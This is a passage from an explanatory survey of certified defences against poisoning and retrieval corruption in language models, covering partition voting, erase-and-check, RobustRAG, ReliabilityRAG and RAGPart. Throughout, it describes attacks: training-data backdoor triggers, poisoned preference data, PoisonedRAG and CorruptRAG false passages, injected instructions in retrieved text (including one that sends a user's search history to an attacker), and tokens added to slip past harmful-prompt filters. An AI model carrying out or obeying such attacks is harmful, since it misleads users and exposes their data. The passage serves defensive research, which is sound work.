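All these certificates assume that one malicious example can give an attacker full control of a voter's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In Wang and Feizi's test, an attacker put a black square on 32 training images and gave them all the same false label, so that the square would later trigger that label. The attack worked on 70% of test images against a single network but on only 23% against 16 voters, although no certificate for 16 voters can cover more than eight changes to the training data.

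In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels it takes to turn each voter toward each class, instead of assuming that one is enough. They then find the combination that alters the result with the fewest changes. If every voter in the example needed three changed labels, a tie would take 135 instead of 45.

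For one type of very wide network on CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 10 parts gave a median certificate of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Splitting into many parts can therefore lose robustness that the individual networks already have. But Levine and Feizi reached 392 with a different classifier, so 10 parts have not been shown to beat the best result for 1,000. The calculation covers only changed labels, and for this type of network it is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

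### Why text generation is harder

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose 20 models vote on every token, and the winner of the tenth vote leads by 18. If an adversary changes the third token, all 20 models will receive different input for the tenth vote, and even those with clean training data may vote differently. The lead of 18 therefore does not by itself guarantee the tenth token.

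Voting on complete answers avoids this problem, but few answers will get more than one vote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and models that agree on the substance will usually word it differently.

Many changes to a text are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends cleaning a surface with bleach and water. Poisoned data that made the answer begin with "To" instead of "You" would hurt nobody, but someone could be hurt if it made the model recommend bleach and ammonia.

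### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two guarantees. An answer is stable if the adversary cannot change any of its first L tokens. It is valid if the adversary cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text.

The stability certificate is the smallest of DPA's certificates for the individual tokens. If the adversary's budget is within that limit, the first token cannot change. The models then receive the same text before the second vote, so the second token cannot change either, and so on up to token L.

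Validity requires a different count, called Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA). For each token of the harmful text, TPA computes how many voters the adversary must corrupt to make that token win, assuming the model has already written the preceding ones. The attack that corrupts the fewest voters moves votes to the harmful token, first from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both equally, and so on down the ranking.

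Suppose 130 of 250 voters choose "water", 120 choose "vinegar" and none choose "ammonia". The lead is only 10, so the stability certificate is 4 or 5. But to force "ammonia", the adversary has to give it more votes than either of the others. Corrupting 83 voters isn't enough, because the other two tokens share the remaining 167 votes and one of them must have at least 84. The adversary has to corrupt 84 voters, so forcing "ammonia" is much harder than changing the output to any other token.

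For a longer harmful text, Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest value over its tokens. This is stricter than necessary when an adversary wants the whole text, because they must win every vote, including the hardest. But the smallest value also covers cases where the conversation already contains the beginning of the harmful text.

The paper's printed formula for TPA contains an error. It gives the harmful token's final number of votes, which equals the number of corrupted voters only if the token started with none. If the leading token has 150 votes and the harmful token has 60, the formula gives 105, but 46 corrupted voters are enough for the harmful token to win. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the validity results below are too high.

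### Tests on language models

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker certified which outside tool an AI agent calls. They split 50,000 training examples covying 150 tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each part. They treated every valid call other than the chosen one as harmful. The median certificate was 249 changes (0.5% of the training set), close to the maximum of 250 for 500 voters.

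The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Choosing a tool took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, though running the models in parallel would reduce the time. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster, but lowered the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 voters start from the same pretrained model, so poisoned pretraining data could affect them all.

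Ghitu and Wicker ran a second experiment on human preference data, which developers use to train models to give helpful and harmless answers. They split the data into 20 parts. The table shows how often the first token was certified and the average number of tokens certified from the start of the text. The harmful texts were unsafe responses from the data set.

| Model | Changes | First token stable (DPA) | Stable length | Harmful first token blocked (TPA) | Blocked length |
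|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 94.6% | 6.1 | 100% | 20.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 0.5 | 54.8% | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 86.3% | 5.8 | 100% | 20.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 0.3 | 26.2% | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 91.8% | 6.3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 0.5 | 38.6% | 8.6 |

The stability certificate covers only the first few words of an answer, even against a single change. Run-off voting extends it to about eight tokens. Validity certificates extend further, but they protect only against the specific text the defender names, so a reworded version of the same dangerous advice needs its own certificate.

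Voting on phrases instead of single tokens saves time. Each model writes several tokens on its own, and the models then vote on the complete phrases. With five-token phrases, certifying validity took about a fifth of the computation that single-token voting needed and gave similar guarantees. Longer phrases would spread the votes over more candidates.

Ghitu and Wicker also propose a certificate for multi-turn conversations. An adversary who wants the model to repeat dangerous advice when the user asks "Are you sure?" has to use the same corrupted voters to win the votes on both answers. An optimisation program finds the largest number of answers that one budget can change. With nine changes, this raised the share of harmful first tokens that were blocked to between 92.6% and 99.0%.

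That result needs caution. The test used batches of 100 prompts, not conversations, and the guarantee limits how many prompts in a batch can fail but doesn't identify which ones. As printed, the program lets the adversary corrupt only voters that already choose the harmful token, which is the opposite of what the proof describes. The program's answer is the number of prompts that fail, but the theorem treats it as the number that survive.

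Splitting the data also helped against an attack far beyond what any of these certificates cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen company or topic, the ensemble reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. The highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

### Erase-and-check

A filter for harmful prompts can work with just one clean view of a prompt, because flagging a single view is enough to block the request, whereas a majority vote needs more clean voters than corrupted ones. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to defend against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request so that a filter no longer recognises it.

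Erase-and-check runs a filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens removed. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker adds at most d tokens to it. Removing those tokens gives P again, so P is one of the versions checked, and erase-and-check must block the altered prompt.

The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter already recognises without the added tokens. It holds for up to d added tokens, with d chosen in advance. On 520 harmful requests, a filter based on the language model Llama 2 recognised 92%, so certified detection is also 92%. DistilBERT, a smaller classifier trained for the task, recognised all 120 requests in its test set.

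These percentages don't depend on d, because they measure only the filter's accuracy on unaltered requests. A filter that flagged everything would score 100%. Increasing d requires more computation and causes more false alarms.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 40 tokens and d = 20, erase-and-check needs 21 checks if all the additions are at the end, and 611 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt. If they can be scattered, it needs about 600 billion, and even with d = 6 it needs 4.6 million. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, erase-and-check with DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens, and 28 seconds for up to six scattered ones. Checking only a random selection of the shortened versions is faster but provides no certificate.

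Every check is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe texts and its errors were independent, 611 checks would block 46% of safe prompts. Real errors are far from independent because the shortened versions resemble each other. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts. With d = 20 and additions only at the end, the Llama 2 filter wrongly blocked about 3% of safe prompts and DistilBERT about 2%. DistilBERT's rate was 1.7% for a block of up to 30 tokens, but that is two of 120 prompts, so the true rate could well be 5%.

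Some false alarms follow from the guarantee. "Explain how thieves break into cars so that I can protect mine" is a reasonable request, but without its last six words it may look harmful. If the filter flags the shorter request, erase-and-check has to block the longer one too, because it cannot distinguish an honest explanation from tokens added to disguise an attack. Kumar and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate their safe prompts, and prompts on sensitive subjects could produce more false alarms than those did.

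This threat model does not cover an attacker who replaces words in the request, because deleting tokens cannot restore the original words. For replacements, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied randomized smoothing to a harmful-prompt detector based on GPT-4o and certified it against an average of about two replaced tokens per prompt.

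## Certified answers when retrieved passages are corrupted

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is useful when the answer lies outside a language model's training data, for example in today's news or a company's internal files. A retriever turns the question and each passage in a document collection into a list of numbers, then picks the k passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. The model receives the question and all k passages in one prompt. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and other search products work this way.

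The collection also exposes the system to attack, because anyone who can edit a Wikipedia article or publish a web page may be able to get text into the prompt without access to the model, its training data or the user's question. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, the first defence with a certificate against such attacks. It adapts the vote counting of the previous section to retrieved passages.

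### The PoisonedRAG attack

A malicious passage must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, met both conditions by starting each passage with the question itself and adding a short false text written by GPT-4, such as a report that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. If a model that saw only the false text did not give the attacker's answer, they asked GPT-4 for another text. One to three attempts were enough on average.

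They planted five such passages for each of 100 questions per data set, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. With the language model PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), 99% from HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several passages) and 91% from MS-MARCO (questions based on Bing searches). Rewording the question before retrieval lowered the success rate on Natural Questions only to 87%, and removing duplicate passages did not lower it.

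These figures come from an extreme case. The system retrieved five passages per question, and on Natural Questions 96% of them were malicious. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the malicious passages outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the right answer. Using a different set-up, Zhang, Xin and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 62% on Natural Questions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The rate fell to 11% and then 3% as they added more passages with the right answer to the collection, partly because the retriever then picked fewer malicious passages.

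An honest majority of passages does not reliably protect a plain RAG system, because all the passages share one prompt and a malicious one can comment on the others. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called CorruptRAG that dismisses the correct answer as outdated and supplies a false "latest" one. In the largest collection that Zhang and colleagues built from Natural Questions, one version of CorruptRAG still succeeded on 20% of questions, compared with 3% for PoisonedRAG. A direct instruction can work even better. When Xiang and colleagues put one passage that told the model what to answer among ten retrieved passages, Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer to 93% of questions from Natural Questions.

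### One answer per passage

RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. By default each group is a single passage, so a malicious passage can corrupt only one of the separate answers.

The threat model allows the adversary to insert up to k′ passages with any content, at any position in the ranking. Xiang and colleagues measure the quality of a response r against a reference answer a with a score M(r, a). The system is τ-robust on a question if

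M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that the adversary can cause.

For question answering, the score is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so the average τ over a test set is the certified accuracy. For longer texts, τ can be any score from 0 to 100.

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question, where each passage's answer can count as a vote. The retriever always returns k passages, so k′ inserted ones push out the k′ benign passages with the lowest rank. The other k − k′ benign passages and their votes don't change. The malicious passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if its lead among the remaining benign votes is greater than k′.

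With k = 10 and k′ = 1, nine benign votes remain. If they split 6 to 3, the adversary can only make it 6 to 4, so the answer is certified. If they split 5 to 4, the adversary can force a tie, so the answer is not certified. In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), each corrupted voter reduced the lead by two. Here each reduces it by one, because the count already leaves out the passage that the malicious one replaced.

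An adversary who can rewrite existing passages is more dangerous than one who can only insert new ones, because any passage could be overwritten, including a high-ranking one with the right answer. The same system can be certified against rewriting, but the certificate has to hold for every choice of rewritten passages. Certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 59% for one rewritten passage, compared with 71% for one inserted passage.

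Larger groups give the model more passages to draw on for each answer but leave fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, and a single malicious passage can control the answer from one of them. It can also shift the later passages into different groups, so the certificate has to cover every position where the adversary might insert it.

### Combining answers by keywords

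Exact voting works badly for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the informative words and phrases from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a keyword in a malicious passage doesn't raise its count. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the keywords that reach a threshold, listed alphabetically, without seeing any passages.

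The threshold is min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.2 and β = 3.

Suppose the nine remaining benign passages all produce an answer to "What is the name of the highest mountain?" Seven of the answers contain "Everest", two contain "Nepal", one contains "Sagarmatha" (the Nepali name) and one contains "K2". If the malicious passage also produces an answer, n is 10 and the threshold is 2.

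"Everest" and "Nepal" always stay, because the adversary cannot remove a benign answer's keywords. "Fuji" can never get in, because no benign answer contains it and the malicious answer can raise its count only to 1. The adversary can choose whether "Sagarmatha" and "K2" get in, because including either in the malicious answer raises its count to 2.

So only four keyword lists are possible, one for each way of including or leaving out those two words. If the malicious passage leads to "I don't know" instead, the threshold is 1.8 and the list contains only "Everest" and "Nepal", which is one of the four. The certification program runs the model on all four lists, which cover every possible malicious passage, and takes the lowest score as τ.

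The number of lists doubles with each keyword the adversary controls. Fifteen such keywords would require 32,768 runs of the model, and beyond that number the program sets τ to 0 without completing the calculation.

With these settings, the guarantee cannot cover two malicious passages. The threshold for ten answers is at most 2, so two malicious answers that agree can insert any word. Xiang and colleagues also tested higher thresholds, which keep out more malicious keywords but also remove more useful ones.

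The printed certification algorithm should also decline to certify whenever the threshold is no higher than the number of malicious answers, but it doesn't check for this. Suppose four benign passages produce an answer and the other five lead to "I don't know". With one malicious answer, n is 5 and the threshold is 1, so the adversary can insert any word, including "Fuji". The algorithm can still issue a certificate because it considers only keywords from the benign answers. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, some of the certified accuracies for the keyword method may be too high.

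### Combining answers token by token

Keywords lose a lot of information when the answer is a paragraph. At each step of writing the answer, RobustRAG's decoding method has the model predict the next token from each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities. The method leaves out passages for which the model is almost certain to reply "I don't know".

If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any passages. Malicious passages cannot influence that choice directly, and the model can often continue a sentence sensibly from the words already written.

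Let G be the gap between the two highest totals among the remaining benign passages. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, k′ malicious passages can change this gap by at most k′. There are four cases:

- If G > η + k′, the gap stays above η, so the system always writes the leading token.
- If |η − k′| < G ≤ η + k′, the adversary can choose between the leading token and the no-passage token, but cannot force any other.
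- If 0 < G ≤ η − k′, the gap can never exceed η, so the system always writes the no-passage token.
- Otherwise the adversary may be able to force a different token, and certification fails.

The table shows what this means for one malicious passage and the three values of η in the main experiments.

| Outcome | η = 0 (short answers) | η = 1 (biographies) | η = 4 (biographies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the leading token | G above 1 | G above 2 | G above 5 |
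| Adversary chooses between two tokens | never | G above 0, up to 2 | G above 3, up to 5 |
| Always the no-passage token | never | never | G above 0, up to 3 |
| No certificate | G of 1 or less | exact tie | exact tie |

The certificates for text generation in the previous section stop at the first token that the adversary can change. RobustRAG's certification program continues past that token by tracing both possibilities and the tokens that follow each. This produces a tree of possible responses, and τ is the lowest score among them.

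The tree can become very large, since twenty tokens with two options each would produce about a million responses. With η = 1, every gap of 2 or less creates a branch. For the biographies at this setting, when there were too many responses to score them all, Xiang and colleagues scored only 100 chosen at random. The worst response may not be among those 100, so the scores are estimates rather than certificates.

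### What the experiments certified

Xiang and colleagues tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, on 100 questions from each question-answering set and 50 requests for a short biography. Google Search supplied ten passages for each question or request, and the adversary could insert one. On multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, certified accuracy was 71% for Mistral and 69% for Llama. Accuracy without an inserted passage was 81% for Mistral and 78% for Llama.

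The next table covers free-text answers. Each cell gives the clean result followed by the certified one, in percent for the two question sets and as a score out of 100 for biographies. The decoding results for biographies use η = 4, which needed no sampling. Retrieval corruption cannot affect a model that retrieves nothing, so its certified result equals its clean one.

| Model and method | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
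|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no retrieval | 8 / 8 | 30 / 30 | 59.4 / 59.4 |
| Mistral, keywords | 71 / 38 | 61 / 26 | 64.8 / 46.6 |
| Mistral, decoding | 62 / 37 | 62 / 29 | 63.4 / 51.2 |
| Llama 2, no retrieval | 2 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 19.6 / 19.6 |
| Llama 2, keywords | 64 / 34 | 56 / 31 | 62.2 / 46.4 |
| Llama 2, decoding | 61 / 31 | 53 / 36 | 62.4 / 41.6 |

Clean accuracy on the two question sets was usually close to that of plain RAG. With Llama, plain RAG scored 61% on RealtimeQA and 57% on Natural Questions, but its certified accuracy is zero. The largest loss was 7 points, for Mistral with decoding on RealtimeQA. Grouping the passages in threes removed this loss but lowered certified accuracy. Biography scores fell more. With η = 4, Llama's score dropped from 71.8 to 62.4. With η = 1 it was 70.6, but the certified score of 38.8 is one of the sampled estimates, as is Mistral's 45.6.

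The no-retrieval rows show that the models answer few news questions correctly on their own, so RobustRAG's certificates are a real gain there. But Mistral alone answers 30% of Natural Questions correctly, slightly more than RobustRAG certifies with either method. Its biographies score 59.4 without retrieval, well above the certified 51.2. Someone who cared only about the worst case would do better on those two tasks by turning retrieval off. When nobody attacks, RobustRAG is much more accurate than Mistral alone on Natural Questions and writes somewhat better biographies.

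With 100 questions, a figure near 35% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the differences between the keyword and decoding methods could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 had similar certified accuracies with the keyword method, 37.8% on RealtimeQA and 37.0% on Natural Questions, but its certified biography score was only 24.0.

The biography scores also depend on an imperfect judge. GPT-3.5 graded each text against a reference that GPT-4 wrote from the person's Wikipedia page. A certified score of 51.2 is therefore a guarantee about this judge's grades, and a biography with that score could still contain a false statement.

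The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of malicious passages rises. When three of the ten retrieved passages were malicious, more than half of the multiple-choice questions still had a certificate. With five, none of the free-text RealtimeQA questions had one, because the useful benign passages could no longer outnumber the malicious ones.

Accuracy in attack tests was much higher than the proofs guarantee. With one malicious passage in ten, Mistral with keywords answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, both against injected instructions and against PoisonedRAG-style texts. Plain RAG's accuracy was 5% against the first attack and 16% against the second. The true robust accuracy of the keyword method on these questions therefore lies between 38% and 72%, provided that the printed algorithm's missing check did not affect the lower figure. Both attacks were designed for plain RAG,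 so an attack on the keyword counts might lower the upper figure.

### Tests by other researchers

Later studies have attacked RobustRAG on newer models. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) put one malicious passage among ten and used 100 questions from each data set. The table gives some of their results in percent. Attack success is the share of questions that received the attacker's answer under the PoisonedRAG attack.

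| Model and questions | Clean accuracy, plain RAG | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | Attack success, plain RAG | Attack success, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 78 | 67 | 38 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 76 | 55 | 51 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 69 | 63 | 39 | 18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 71 | 55 | 61 | 34 |

RobustRAG does much worse on HotpotQA because the model sees each passage separately. To answer "Where did the director of this film go to school?", the model may need one passage that names the director and another that describes the director's education. Neither is enough alone, so the benign passages lead to "I don't know" or to guesses, while the malicious passage supplies a complete false answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, but they did not test this.

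The newer figures are also noisy. With Llama, RobustRAG was more accurate on HotpotQA under attack (64% to 68%) than without an attack (55%).

Tan and colleagues tested the keyword version with eight retrieved passages, about a fifth of them malicious. Attacks succeeded between 7% and 24% of the time. A malicious passage can also prevent a correct answer without making the model give the attacker's answer. With the model Vicuna-7B on MS-MARCO, the attacker's answer appeared only 7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 59% to 40%.

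A simpler scheme in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) takes a majority vote among the separate answers and treats answers with similar meanings as the same. It lowered attack success from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Separating the passages keeps malicious passages from affecting the answers drawn from benign ones, but enough benign passages must still contain the right answer.

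All these figures are attack results. None of the three studies recomputed RobustRAG's certified accuracy for the newer models, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model might extract the right answer from more passages, so that the answer wins by larger margins, but this has not been measured.

Estimates of RobustRAG's running time also differ. Xiang and colleagues found that it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as plain RAG. The increase is well below tenfold because each of the ten separate prompts is short. Quan and colleagues found that it took about five to seven times as long, or 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per question. In Tan and colleagues' test, the keyword version took 26 to 27 seconds. Hardware and implementation probably explain much of the difference, so anyone planning to use the method would have to time it on their own system.

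### From a test score to a live system

RobustRAG's certification program needs the benign passages and the reference answer. A developer has both for a test set, but a deployed system has no reference answer, and the passages it retrieves may already include malicious ones. Certification can therefore measure the system's robustness on a test set before deployment, but it cannot establish whether a user's question is provably safe or detect an attack in progress.

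Plain voting allows a weaker check during use, by the same argument that lets DPA certify predictions from a poisoned training set. If the leading answer is more than 2k′ votes ahead among the passages the system received, clean retrieval would have produced the same answer, whether or not it is correct. With k′ = 1, a vote of 7 to 3 would pass.

Both kinds of guarantee depend on the limit k′, which a defender cannot directly enforce. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control many of the top results of a trusted search engine. That argument is less convincing for a collection that anyone can add to. The limit also applies to the number of malicious passages, not the number of attackers or documents. When Zou and colleagues built a chatbot on Wikipedia, they split each article into passages of 100 words, so a single malicious article could supply several passages.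 If all five retrieved passages are malicious, as is usual with PoisonedRAG, no way of combining the answers could help.

The certificate covers only the text of the final answer. Xiang and colleagues mention injected instructions to send a user's search history to an attacker. If the model could use tools while answering from a single passage, it might send the history before any votes were counted. Each single-passage run must therefore be limited to returning text.

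*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up to RobustRAG and shares three of its authors. They say that reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities inevitably loses information, and they find that RobustRAG struggles with complex writing tasks. ReliabilityRAG instead removes passages that contradict the majority and gives the rest to the model together. This preserves more information but requires assumptions about how malicious passages differ from benign ones.

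RobustRAG does not keep malicious passages out of the retrieved set, and vote counting is hard to apply during retrieval. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that DPA's guarantee applies to a single decision, whereas a retriever selects several passages. Retrievers also select passages by relevance, which is a poor test of truth. A passage that places Mount Everest in Spain is about as relevant to "Where is Mount Everest located?" as one that places it between Nepal and Tibet, so a retriever that works correctly may return both.

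## Retrieval guarantees that assume poison looks different

RobustRAG's certificate holds whatever the malicious passages contain. Several defences from 2025 and 2026 instead filter or combine passages before the model answers, and most of their guarantees assume limits on both the number and behaviour of malicious passages. A defender can try to limit the number, but the adversary decides what the passages contain.

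A filter cannot tell from a passage's text alone whether the passage is true. The sentence "Managers can approve expenses up to $50,000" may be true at one company and false at another, and a filter that sees only the sentence and the question must treat both cases alike. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) states this as an impossibility theorem for every fixed rule that accepts or rejects text by its content. As stated, the theorem is false, because a rule that rejects everything lets no malicious text through, but the problem does apply to any rule that accepts honest text of the same kind. A defence therefore needs other evidence, such as agreement between passages, their search rank or a record of who wrote them.

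### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set without contradictions

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG first has the model answer from each passage separately, and it drops passages that lead to "I don't know". A smaller language model, trained to detect contradictions, then compares every pair of answers. The system builds a graph with one point per passage and joins two points if their answers probably contradict each other. It finds the largest set of passages with no joined pair, and the larger model writes the final answer from the full text of those passages.

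If several sets tie, the system picks the one with higher-ranked passages, because Shen and colleagues expect the top search results to be the hardest for attackers to reach. Finding the largest set can take exponential time, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the retriever returns five passages, numbered by rank. Passage 2 is malicious and leads to the answer "Sydney", while the others lead to "Canberra". A perfect detector marks passage 2 as contradicting each of the others, so the largest set without contradictions is {1, 3, 4, 5}.

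This works for any number of passages if all benign answers agree, every malicious answer contradicts every benign one, and the detector makes no mistakes. A set without contradictions then cannot mix benign and malicious passages. If fewer than half the passages are malicious, the largest such set contains exactly the benign passages.

A real detector makes mistakes. Suppose it misses the contradictions between passage 2, which is malicious, and passages 1, 3 and 4. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} then ties with {1, 3, 4, 5} and wins because its passages rank higher. If the malicious passage had ranked last, three missed contradictions would not have been enough, because the benign set would have won the tie.

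False alarms also help the attacker. If the detector wrongly marks passages 3 and 5 as contradictory, the largest benign sets have only three members. If it also misses the contradictions between passage 2 and passages 1 and 4, {1, 2, 4} wins the tie.

### The theorem for an imperfect detector

Let k be the number of passages, k′ the number of malicious ones and m = k − k′ the number of benign ones. The detector raises a false alarm between two benign answers with probability at most ε₁, and misses a contradiction between a benign and a malicious answer with probability at most ε₂. The main theorem requires

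k′ ≤ k/5, ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1)/((1 + δ)em),

for some constants μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. Under these conditions, the probability that the largest set contains a malicious passage falls exponentially as k grows, once k is large enough.

For ten passages, two of them malicious, μ = 1/4 requires a false-alarm rate below 3.1% and a miss rate below about 23%. For 100 passages, 20 of them malicious, the false-alarm rate must be below 0.31%. The detector that Shen and colleagues use is 91% accurate on ordinary test pairs and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult ones. Those tests measure a choice among three labels, so they don't show whether the theorem's conditions hold.

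Even if they do, the proof guarantees little for short lists. One of its two failure terms is e^(−μ(m − 1)/6), which is above 50% for ten passages with one or two malicious ones, whatever the value of μ. Shen and colleagues therefore simulated short lists, drawing 5,000 random graphs per setting with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%. Malicious passages almost never entered the largest set until about three of ten passages, or seven of 20, were malicious.

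The simulations also assume that the detector's errors are independent, which is doubtful because benign answers are often nearly identical. With independent errors and a 20% miss rate, the detector misses the contradictions between a malicious answer and all nine benign answers about once in two million cases. If an attacker finds wording that causes the detector to fail, it may miss all nine contradictions at once, and the probability of this could be 20% or more.

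Shen and colleagues defend the assumption that poisoned passages contradict benign ones by pointing out that a targeted attack has to produce an answer that benign passages would not. That is convincing for false facts, but an answer that gives "Canberra" and adds a harmful link contradicts nothing. A passage could also lead the model to a correct answer when read alone, but contain an instruction that takes effect only when other passages are present. It would pass every comparison and then enter the shared prompt.

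### ReliabilityRAG in tests

The table shows results for one injected instruction among ten passages, at the top or bottom of the ranking. Natural Questions figures are in percent, and biography scores are out of 100.

| Model and method | Natural Questions: clean | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies: clean | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, plain RAG | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 | 72.9 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
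| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG does best on long answers. Without an attack, its biographies score about as well as those of plain RAG, while RobustRAG's score 14 to 20 points lower. But its robustness was measured here against particular attacks, which were not designed to fool the contradiction detector.

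With four malicious passages among ten, ReliabilityRAG still answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. For this test, Shen and colleagues replaced passages that lacked the right answer with rewordings of passages that contained it. In the original question sets, only 19% to 31% of passages contained the answer word for word, so a typical list of ten has only two or three clearly useful passages, and two or three malicious ones could match them in number.

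For longer lists, the system draws 20 random samples of two passages each and compares the resulting answers. A passage's chance of selection falls by 10% with each step down the ranking. With 50 passages, the top one has about 10% of the total weight and the bottom 25 together have 6.7%, so an attacker gains more from controlling the top passage than from controlling the bottom half.

If malicious passages have 10% of the weight, a sample of two is clean with probability 0.9², or 81%. At least half of the 20 samples are clean with probability at least 97.9%. Shen and colleagues give this figure as the probability of a robust answer, but a clean majority is enough only if the detector is perfect. Their theorem for an imperfect detector holds only if at most a fifth of the answers are malicious. Their formula would require about 19,000 samples to guarantee that with the same confidence.

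### RAGPart and RAGMask: defending the retriever

RAGPart and RAGMask act earlier, when the retriever chooses documents. They defend against an attacker who adds text to an irrelevant document to make the retriever select it.

RAGPart splits every document into N parts and computes each part's embedding, the list of numbers that the retriever compares with the question. For every possible choice of n parts, it averages their embeddings, which produces C(N, n) versions of the collection. The retriever finds the p best documents in each version, and the system keeps the p documents that appear most often.

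If b of a document's N parts contain poison, the share of n-part combinations that are clean is C(N − b, n)/C(N, n). A majority argument requires this share to exceed one half. When one part is poisoned, the share is 1 − n/N, so n must be less than N/2. For example, if one of five parts is poisoned and the parts are combined in pairs, six of the ten combinations are clean.

That is not enough when the retriever returns several documents. Suppose p is 2 and the malicious document is listed in the four versions that contain its poison. One honest document appears in all ten lists, and three others share the remaining six places equally. The malicious document ranks second overall because it appears four times, while those three appear twice each.

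For classification, a similar defence tolerates b < (N − 1)/2 poisoned parts. According to *RAGPart & RAGMask*, returning only one document can restore that guarantee for retrieval, but makes the system much less useful. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the clean combinations agree on which document to return.

RAGPart therefore relies mainly on averaging. If one part's embedding has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and another's has 0.1, their average has 0.5. Joining the two texts before computing the embedding could let the poisoned words dominate. The paper's theoretical result is that averaging suppresses poison better than joining the text, which compares the two methods but does not certify robustness. An attacker who writes the whole document can also put the question in every part, leaving no clean combination.

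RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs and hides a few tokens at a time in each. If hiding them lowers a document's similarity to the question by at least a set amount, RAGMask removes those tokens, then ranks the documents again. This assumes that poison depends on a few tokens. An unpoisoned document whose relevance depends on one sentence could lose that sentence too.

Both defences lowered attack success in tests with two question sets, four retrievers and four kinds of poison, one of which spread its tokens throughout the document. An attack counted as a success if the retriever returned at least one malicious document, whether or not that document would have led a language model to a wrong answer.

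### PRA-RAG: a limit on movement

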